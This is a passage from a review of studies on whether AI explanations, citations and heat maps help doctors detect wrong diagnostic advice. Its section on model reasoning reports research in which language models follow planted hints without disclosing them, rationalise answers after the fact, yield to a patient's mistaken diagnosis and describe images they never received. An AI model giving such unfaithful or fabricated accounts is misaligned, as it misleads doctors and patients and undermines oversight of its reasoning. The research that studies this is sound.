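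A trial with an easier task would need far fewer doctors. If their first answers were right two thirds of the time, as in the three-phase melanoma study, about 325 cases of wrong advice per group would be enough. But we would learn less from such a task about the diseases doctors rarely see. The trial could instead count a referral or a biopsy as a successful response to wrong advice. It could then also use cases in which the doctor's first answer was wrong, which are most cases for non-specialists.

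## Written reasons and citations from language models

A concept list contains only the findings its developers thought of. A language model can use anything the doctor types in, including that the rash has lasted a year, and can explain in plain sentences why this suggests lymphoma. That explanation might supply some of the knowledge a family doctor lacks, but the model can argue just as convincingly for a wrong diagnosis.

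### How a model produces its reasons

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so it matters whether the reasons come before or after the diagnosis.

In step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought, the reasons come first. The model generates reasons r from the case x, and then a diagnosis y from both:

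r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r).

The reasons can influence the diagnosis because they are part of the model's input when it produces the diagnosis. But the input also includes the case, so the model can compute the diagnosis directly from the case without using the reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adds that many products hide the full reasoning and show users only a summary, sometimes from a smaller model.

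A justification written afterwards reverses the order:

y ~ p(y | x), then r ~ p(r | x, y).

When a system makes its diagnosis first and writes its reasons afterwards, the reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built such a system for chest X-rays. An image network picks a finding, such as pneumonia, and a text generator then explains it. The generator was trained on sentences from real radiology reports, so it produces what radiologists tend to write about pneumonia. If a similar system for skin diagnosed lymphoma because of a paper ruler in the photo, its text would probably describe patches and wrinkling rather than the ruler.

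For citations, the system first searches a library. CORA, the system that Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave to physicians, works in four steps.

1. A language model plans the search and may split the question into parts.
2. The system fetches the 50 closest passages from a dermatology textbook and 72 clinical guidelines.
3. The language model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
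4. A ranking program picks the ten best passages. A second language model answers from them and lists the ones it used.

The model generates its list of passages the same way it generates the rest of its answer. It has instructions to use only the passages it was given, but it may still answer from what it learned in training and list a passage on the same subject.

### Do the stated reasons drive the answer?

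A fluent explanation can convince people without accurately describing how a model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that such explanations may give people unjustified confidence in the model's output. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but measurements inside the model showed that it had also used a stored rule of thumb for adding numbers of about that size. Barez, Wu and colleagues also found that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used step-by-step reasoning treated it as an account of how the model works.

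A common way to test a model's stated reasons in medicine is to delete one from the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. For each reasoning step, the model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time, and only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

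In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models, using 150 questions. In one question, about a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited both findings, but only deleting the heart defect changed its answer. Overall, removing a cited item changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach right answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

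The low percentages have a more innocent explanation. A dermatologist with four good reasons to suspect lymphoma would usually still suspect it with three. Easy questions contain more evidence than needed, and models mostly get them right, so correct answers should change less often when evidence is deleted. Some of the changes also seem to be noise. When Bolla and colleagues reworded questions without altering the clinical content, an average of about 22% of answers changed across the six models, nearly as many as when they removed a cited item.

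*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), avoids part of this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. The researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age or the severity of the disease. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so keeping it was usually fine, but it is more worrying that the reasoning so often ignored the change. When asked about preventing chronic mountain sickness, one model wrote about acute mountain sickness, which had been in the original question. The researchers could read the reasoning only of small models, and stronger ones may follow the question more closely.

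A non-specialist can catch this kind of mistake. The family doctor knows how long this patient has had the rash and where it is, and doesn't need to know dermatology to notice that the reasons describe a different patient.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

Spotting an influence that the text never mentions is much harder. Afolabi and colleagues tested three models that answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. When a line was added to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in about half of the cases, and the other two models' reasoning almost never did. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier test outside medicine in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

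Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because a few sentences can't report everything that happened in a large network. They tested three small models on general reasoning questions and looked at cases where the model had followed a hint without mentioning it. In many of their tests, replacing the whole reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in up to 60%, so the written steps did affect the answer. When a hint came from "a Stanford professor", one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. Extra attempts barely increased mentions of hints hidden in the formatting.

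They are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but this does little to help a doctor catch an error. The doctor normally reads only one set of reasons. If those reasons omit the influence that decided the answer, they contain no sign of the error, however accurate the other sentences are.

Doctors may supply such hints themselves, for example by uploading the photograph with the note "eczema?". *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested a related situation, in which a patient pressed a mistaken diagnosis on the model over three turns of conversation. On average, models switched to the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% of the time when it resembled the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, but even GPT-5.6 Luna switched in 15.7% of the conversations where the two diagnoses were similar. If a doctor's guess has a similar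 effect, the system will sometimes repeat the doctor's mistake and give reasons for it.

A model's reasons can even describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were not attached, it reported disease far more often than normal results, and melanoma was among its common answers for skin. If a photograph fails to upload, a model could therefore return a cancer diagnosis with a detailed description of the lesion.

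The descriptions looked the same as those the models wrote about real images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average without seeing any X-rays, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. This result reflects how guessable the questions were as much as it reflects the models. But it shows that a convincing description of an X-ray is no evidence that a model used one.

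This problem may be fixable. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the rate of answers based on missing or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models stopped describing blank images, but they also refused to answer questions about some valid ones. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image from the right field, such as another patient's scan.

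### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Reasons that don't reflect the model's computation might still help a doctor who can check them against the patient. The best evidence for this is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 published cases, answering in free text. Each case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image.

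Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The standard answer counts here as advice without an explanation, although it was about 63 words long and sometimes included a brief reason. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words.

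| | Standard answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Model's first diagnosis right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when right | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Radiologists followed it when wrong | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

The two figures in each range are for diagnoses with correct explanations and diagnoses with incorrect ones. With step-by-step reasons, every wrong diagnosis came with an incorrect explanation, so there is only one figure for wrong diagnoses.

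Step-by-step reasons improved the radiologists' results by 12.2 points over no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2) and by 7.2 points over the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). The 7.2-point gain was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, but it is still larger than the gain from any heat map or concept list over advice alone in the experiments with doctors described so far.

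Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with the standard answer (last row of the table). This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasons helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The reasons look protective only when compared with the list of five diagnoses, which made radiologists much more likely to follow a wrong first diagnosis. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth.

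A rough calculation shows where the 7.2 points came from. The published percentages fit groups of 24 radiologists with the standard answer and 23 with step-by-step reasons. On that basis, the first group followed right diagnoses 88.9% of the time and the second 92.4%. Multiplying by how often the model was right gives the share of all cases that radiologists got right by agreeing with it:

- standard answer: 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%
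- step-by-step reasons: 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%

Step-by-step reasons had a 7.2-point advantage over the standard answer. About 4.4 of these points come from GPT-4 getting one more case in twenty right when it reasoned first, and the other 2.8 come from radiologists agreeing more often with correct diagnoses. Cases with wrong diagnoses added nothing to the advantage, but there were only four of them with step-by-step reasons, compared with five with the standard answer. Radiologists may therefore have done slightly better on each one, though the study is too small to tell.

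Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis also often gave another wrong one. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, which implies that the step-by-step group found the right answer on at most about 30% of the cases that the model got wrong. They followed the model on another 30%, so in roughly 40% or more they rejected its diagnosis and gave a different wrong one. In a clinic, they could have ordered another test instead.

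Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the better diagnoses. Step-by-step reasons still outperformed the standard answer in a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But a second analysis, limited to cases where GPT-4's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, found no significant effect of the reasons. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the standard answer and 95.8% with the list. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI advice made the most difference. With accuracy this high, it must also leave out nearly all the wrong advice, so it can't show whether reasons help doctors catch errors.

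Mistakes in the explanations did not seem to make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. When a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation was right, they followed it 94.0% of the time if the explanation was incorrect and 90.8% if it was correct. Perhaps they looked at the scan, agreed with the diagnosis and ignored the reasoning, which is sensible for someone who can read the scan.

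The researchers also compared radiologists with different backgrounds. The 57 general radiologists did better with step-by-step reasons than with the list, but the advantage over the standard answer narrowly missed significance (P = 0.0504). The 66 with a subspecialty, such as neuroradiology, were scored only on cases from their own field. Compared with no AI, they scored 13.0 points higher with step-by-step reasons, which was significant, and 7.9 points higher with the standard answer, which was not. Some radiologists belonged to both groups, and the groups saw different cases, so this comparison can't show who benefits more. Results for neuroradiologists on abdominal scans would have been more useful here, because they aren't specialists in that field.

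Written reasons have helped people catch errors on a task outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the American law school admission test. With written reasons from a language model, participants recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers and agreed with 89.2% of its right ones, the best results of any kind of support tested. They answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer and 60% for the model alone. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. Readers can check an argument on such a test using only what is on the page, but to check an argument for lymphoma they must already know the relevant facts about skin disease.

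### Written reasons compared with heat maps

The participants in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues were closer to non-specialists. They were 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays, but most were not radiologists. Each participant looked at 80 X-rays and decided whether the finding suggested by an AI was present. They saw the finding alone, with a heat map, with a written reason, or with both, for 20 X-rays each. The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays. Participants believed they were using four different models, but the same network made all the predictions.

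Three radiologists also rated how clinically correct each explanation was. This is separate from faithfulness. A sentence about a cloudy area in the lower left lung can be true of the X-ray even if the network never used that area, and even if the suggested diagnosis is wrong.

Across all the X-rays, no kind of support did significantly better than another. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They were most easily misled when a wrong finding came with a largely correct description. They were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

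Participants' readiness to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor. In those cases, they were 6.6 points more accurate with a written reason than with a heat map. The AI was 70% accurate, and at that level such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. By the break-even formula, written reasons would probably have been harmful overall with a less accurate AI.

When a good explanation came with a right finding or a poor one with a wrong finding, the combination of text and heat map was the most useful. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone, possibly because the text and heat map can contradict each other. If the text describes the lower left lung but the heat map highlights the right shoulder, a doctor can see that something is wrong without being able to diagnose the X-ray. But when a good explanation came with a wrong finding or a poor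 one with a right finding, the combination seemed to make participants less accurate than no explanation.

Participants liked written reasons best and rated them the most useful. They also thought the "model" with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors would pick written reasons, even though they made wrong advice harder to reject in this experiment.

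### Why visible reasoning may invite deference

Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trust text too much because it sounds assertive and human. Lack and colleagues develop this idea, arguing that phrases like "on reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem able to weigh evidence, and so make it seem like something a person could hand a judgment over to. They think people defer only if they also believe that the system knows better than they do. People who believe this may let the system's conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence, as patients often do with a doctor's conclusion.

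A family doctor facing a possible lymphoma has good reason to believe that the system knows more about the disease, so if the paper's account is right, non-specialists should be especially likely to defer. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. Its account also implies that people will agree with wrong advice more often whenever they see reasoning. Agreement with wrong advice rose with the written reasons on chest X-rays, but apparently not with the step-by-step reasons in radiology. The X-ray participants had less expertise than the radiologists, which may explain the difference, but the systems and tasks differed too.

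Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, which goes too far. A written reason, such as that the patches are on skin shielded from the sun, gives the doctor something to check on the patient that a diagnosis of "lymphoma" alone does not. Their argument better supports a warning against treating the mere presence of reasons as evidence for the diagnosis.

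### Citations and the physicians who judged them

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the doctor can read the source. The source also adds information from outside the model.

Chanda and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then gave a final answer. Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA.

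No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. Some of the gain may have come from letting people look at the question a second time.

The researchers then separated the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
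| Uptake of right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a passage supported a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no support for it. These rates are imprecise because they come from 48 decisions, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

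The cause of the gap is less certain because the physicians judged for themselves whether a citation was supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. Someone who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously, and someone who was sure of their own answer may have rejected both CORA's answer and the passage. In either case, the rating would partly reflect the physician's opinion of the answer. To measure how much citations themselves sway physicians, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

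The ratings did contain real information. For 192 questions, three physicians judged the citations, and the researchers took the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Citation judged supportive | 143 | 11 |
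| No supportive citation | 25 | 13 |

A doctor who became suspicious whenever no citation supported the answer would have doubted 13 of the 24 wrong answers, but also 25 of the 168 right ones. The lack of a supporting citation is a useful warning sign, much better than the position of the heat-map highlights in the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues. But the other 11 wrong answers had apparent support, and the physicians' decisions suggest that they would be least likely to resist these.

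A true passage can seem to support a wrong answer. Suppose the patient with the rash around the hips has eczema, but the system answers "lymphoma" and cites a textbook passage that describes early skin lymphoma as dry, reddish patches in places that clothing covers. The patient's rash matches this description, but eczema can match it too. The same problem arises with similar cases. To notice it, the doctor has to work out what else would fit the description, which is hard for a non-specialist.

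Conditions in the study also favoured careful checking. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. The study used only questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. A doctor in a busy clinic may not open the source at all. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that under 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. Because the participants worked in dermatology, the study also can't show how well a family doctor would judge whether a passage supports a diagnosis. The language-model experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues did include primary care physicians, but it tested written reasons without citations.

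### Older models in the experiments with doctors

All three experiments with doctors used models that are now well behind the best. Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4, and Kayser and colleagues used a small network they had trained themselves. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because hospitals can run it on their own computers, which helps protect patient data. On recent case reports, CORA was right 62.2% of the time with Llama-4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. Models stronger than GPT-5 are now available.

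By the break-even formula, a more accurate model could make written reasons and citations look more beneficial in a new trial, even if doctors were no better at spotting the remaining errors. Retrieval may also improve a more accurate model's answers less. Adding the library raised GPT-5's score on the exam questions by only 0.3 points, compared with 8.6 points for the weakest model tested. When a model already answers most questions correctly, the main purpose of citations is to let the doctor check its answers.

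## How much the doctor's own knowledge matters

A doctor can only check a heat map, a list of findings or a citation by comparing it with what they already know about the disease. This is hardest for the doctors who know least, who also have the most to gain from the AI's advice.

Experiments often find that AI help makes doctors more accurate. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed dermatoscope images with and without a model called PanDerm. Using it raised accuracy by 17% among the least skilled clinicians, 12% in the middle group and 6% among the most skilled. Overall, clinicians using PanDerm scored 80% and PanDerm alone scored 81%, so they must have corrected its wrong answers about as often as they rejected its right ones.

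This pattern dates back at least to a 2020 skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues. According to *Man, Machine, or Both?*, clinicians working with AI did better than either alone, and the less experienced gained the most. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites the same experiment to warn that less experienced physicians may also be more susceptible to wrong advice. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* describes similar evidence on skin cancer. Experienced clinicians largely ignored the AI when they were confident, while inexperienced ones were more likely to accept output that contradicted their first opinion, which put them at risk when the AI was poor.

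Researchers disagree about whether general medical training is enough to protect a doctor from being misled by AI errors, or whether the doctor needs to know the particular disease or type of image. Xu and colleagues even cite the Tschandl experiment on both sides, first as evidence that medical experience makes little difference and later to support their own finding that experts adopt AI more carefully.

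### An experiment with the public, students and physicians

Besides the 153 primary care physicians, Xu and colleagues recruited 623 members of the public and 320 medical students. They released the results as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged twelve photographs with one of four kinds of support:

- the AI's diagnosis and its confidence;
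- the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map;
- the diagnosis with three similar images, all of which carried the diagnosis that the AI proposed;
- the diagnosis with written reasons from the language model GPT-4V.

A separate network made the diagnosis, and the researchers then prompted GPT-4V to explain it briefly from the photograph. Whenever the network was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer.

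Members of the public judged whether a mole was a melanoma or harmless, after a short lesson on warning signs such as asymmetry and irregular borders. The AI was right on ten of each person's twelve photographs. Physicians and students had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses in free text, mostly for photographs of eczema, Lyme disease, cutaneous T-cell lymphoma and the rash pityriasis rosea. Their AI was right on about 79% of photographs.

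The network reached 79% because the researchers chose which photographs to show. On its test images, it identified an average of only 47.8% of cases across the four main diseases, so the physicians' gains are weak evidence of how much it would help in a clinic.

### What the reasons did for the public

AI advice raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 83.3%.

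The table gives the change in accuracy for each kind of support. The last column shows how often the AI must be right for that support to be better than no AI, according to the break-even formula.

| Support | AI right (points) | AI wrong (points) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
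| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The break-even points are almost identical, because every explanation increased the gain and the loss in roughly the same proportion. Compared with the diagnosis alone, written reasons multiplied the gain by about 1.6 and the loss by about 1.4. One would expect this if the reasons made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when they should.

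Adding written reasons to the AI's diagnosis raises doctors' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong. The reasons therefore improve accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5/11.3). The AI in the experiment was well above that. But if the errors that the reasons introduce are three times as harmful as those they remove, the threshold rises to about 80%, and an AI that is right 83% of the time only just exceeds it.

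These thresholds are rough. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss from written reasons was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was significant, at 11.3 points (interval about 1 to 22). It is therefore fairly certain that the reasons made people more dependent on the AI's accuracy, but much less certain exactly where they stop being worthwhile.

The quality of the written explanations seemed to matter little to the public. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people accepted the diagnosis anyway, and written explanations still raised their accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar images did.

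A reason could also be accurate but misleading. One photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, a harmless mole with an unusual appearance, which the network had classified as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the accurate observation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues note that the written reasons rarely contained invented features, but often included warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, but someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a sign of melanoma will probably take the sentence as confirmation of the network's diagnosis.

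### The physicians' results

The physicians' accuracy improved far more than the public's. Their first-listed diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, up 21.5 points from 11.5%. Their top three included the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases, up 43.5 points from 16.1%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly with any kind of support.

The study can't rank the types of explanation for physicians. Their first-listed diagnoses improved most, by 25.8 points, when the AI gave only its diagnosis, and least, by 17.7 points, when it gave written reasons. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. But the 8.1-point difference was not significant, and its interval runs from 4 points in favour of written reasons to 21 points against them. When the AI was wrong, physicians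 given written reasons did 2.8 points better than those given only the diagnosis, with an interval from −9 to 15.

One apparent benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. Without AI, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, but with written reasons the correlation was 0.49. Confidence also matched accuracy better with written reasons than with other support when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know when they are unsure can refer the patient, so better-matched confidence could be more valuable than a small gain in accuracy. Judging from its p-value, however, the 0.49 correlation is based on fewer than 30 data points, so the result needs repeating.

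### Did the physicians catch the errors?

Zewe sums up the study by saying that clinicians "caught AI errors". In the same article, Xu says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. But these physicians' first diagnosis was right in fewer than one case in eight.

The physicians had so few right answers to begin with that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The public started near 70% accuracy, and wrong advice made them lose between a fifth and a third of their right answers. If the physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only two to four points.

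The study was too small to detect a drop of that size reliably. Around half of the physicians diagnosed each photograph before seeing the advice, and each of them saw two or three wrong predictions. If those photographs were of average difficulty, there were perhaps 20 to 30 decisions in which a physician began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one. That is about five to eight decisions for each of the four kinds of support. The results are compatible both with physicians being very good at resisting wrong advice and with their being no better at it than the public.

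To find out whether physicians caught the AI's errors, we would need to know how often they adopted its wrong diagnoses. If the AI were wrong on 100 photographs and physicians switched from their first diagnosis to the AI's on 30 of them, regardless of whether their own was right, about three of those switches would replace a right diagnosis. The other 27 would replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which would not change the accuracy score. Such a switch could still harm a patient, for example if the physician had suspected a drug reaction and switched to eczema when the patient had lymphoma.

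The preprint gives examples of photographs on which physicians followed the wrong prediction, but doesn't report how often they did so overall. The researchers plan to share their data, so someone could calculate that rate from the free-text answers without a new experiment. The physicians also stated whether they would refer the patient or order a biopsy. Those answers could show whether wrong advice ever made them cautious, but the preprint reports only how wrong advice affected accuracy, confidence and deference.

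The AI was right on eight of the ten photographs of the four main diseases. If its wrong advice left the physicians' accuracy unchanged, the overall gain of 21.5 points implies a gain of about 27 points when the AI was right, to roughly 38%. In those cases, the physicians would have put a different diagnosis first about six times out of ten, but included the right one in their top three about 70% of the time. Many of them seem to have treated the AI's diagnosis as one possibility to keep in mind.

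That is a sensible way for non-specialists to use advice, and it would limit the damage from wrong advice. But it is general caution, so it also makes them miss right answers. Calling it error detection would require evidence that they were more cautious when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues give a reason to doubt that physicians are immune to an AI's errors. They cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI that was right 84% of the time reduced the gap between primary care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while one that was right only 47% of the time widened it. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians using less accurate AI may adopt its wrong predictions, especially in harder cases. Before they selected the photographs, their own network was about as accurate as the AI that widened the gap.

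### Deference and baseline skill

Xu and colleagues also tried to identify which participants deferred to the AI. Participants counted as deferential if they never got a photograph right when the AI was wrong.

Members of the public who tended to defer to the AI were less accurate before they saw its advice (65.8%) than the others (72.5%). The gap among physicians was larger, about 19 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that wrong advice most easily misleads the people who most need the AI's help.

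This is plausible, but the definition would produce some of the gap even if deference had nothing to do with skill. By definition, non-deferential people gave the right answer on at least one photograph that the AI got wrong. They usually had that answer before they saw the AI's output, since the AI can't have supplied it, and one right answer in twelve raises first-round accuracy by about eight points. A fairer test would compare the two groups' first answers only on photographs that the AI got right.

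The label "deferential" is even less informative for physicians. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of misdiagnosing both of two photographs that the AI got wrong, and would then be counted as deferential. So would a physician who rejected the AI's diagnosis but substituted a different wrong one.

Deferring was also a good strategy in this experiment. Members of the public who tended to defer to the AI gained 9.3 points from it, and the others gained 3.8. People who are less accurate than the AI and can't tell when it is wrong do best to follow it, as Chen and colleagues' theorem implies. The habit becomes a problem when they carry it over to a disease on which the AI performs poorly.

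The medical students did the same task as the physicians, so they are a better comparison than the public. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (interval 0.4 to 13), and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease (interval 2 to 12). Being a physician and knowing more about skin disease both seem to help, by similar amounts. But people who know more also get more photographs right on their own, and the deferential label doesn't separate this from resisting bad advice.

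*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the university department where Xu works, says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the figures for years of practice are less consistent. Participants with ten to twenty years of medical experience were clearly less often deferential than those with one to three years. Those with five to ten years, or more than twenty, did not differ significantly from the one-to-three-year group.

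One of the better predictors of deference was a non-medical test of three short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a patch of mould doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 40 days, how long does it take to cover half the loaf? Higher scorers were less often deferential, both among physicians alone and among physicians and students together. A habit of questioning their first answer may protect people when they lack the relevant knowledge, though high scorers may also have been better at the diagnoses.

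### Seeing the advice first

The researchers also varied when participants saw the advice. One group made a diagnosis from the photograph alone, then saw the advice and answered again. The other group saw the photograph and the advice together, answered, and then answered again after the advice disappeared. Everyone answered twice, so a difference between the groups can't come from only one group having had a second look.

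Whether people made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice or saw the advice immediately made little difference to their final accuracy. Physicians who diagnosed first were 2 points less accurate than those who saw the advice immediately, with an interval from 9 points lower to 5 points higher. For the public, the difference was half a point. People who saw the advice first did not become measurably more or less accurate when they reconsidered without it.

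By contrast, among physicians given written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Columbia DBMI describes this as a weak point in the protection that clinical training provides. But the 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of support and order, with about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment for other characteristics, it was 12 points and not significant, with an interval from −4 to 29. Among physicians given only the diagnosis, the order made almost no difference to deference.

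Among the public, deference was about 8 points higher on average when the advice came first. The difference went in the same direction for all four kinds of support but was not significant for any of them. Anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgment towards it, would explain this. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The evidence that this reduces deference is weak, but committing first did not detectably reduce accuracy.

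### Radiologists and other physicians with wrong advice

The 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues addressed a simpler question, whether physicians agreed with the advice. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each assessed eight patients using a chest X-ray, a short history and a proposed diagnosis. The advice was right for six and wrong for two.

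Human experts had written all of the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI, and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Each diagnosis came with a list of findings. For the wrong diagnoses, the researchers wrote plausible findings that supported the mistake, so the physicians saw something close to a wrong diagnosis with a written explanation.

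The researchers counted an answer as correct if the physician disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, whatever alternative the physician gave. This scoring suits non-specialists better than the skin experiment's, because it gives credit for noticing an error.

The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published results and could be off by a point or so.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
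|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 91% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Accepted wrong advice both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice both times | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The non-specialists accepted right advice only 13 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with 41 points for radiologists. Each group made about 250 decisions after receiving wrong advice, so the difference in how often they accepted it is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists also rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, while non-specialists rated it 0.4 points lower.

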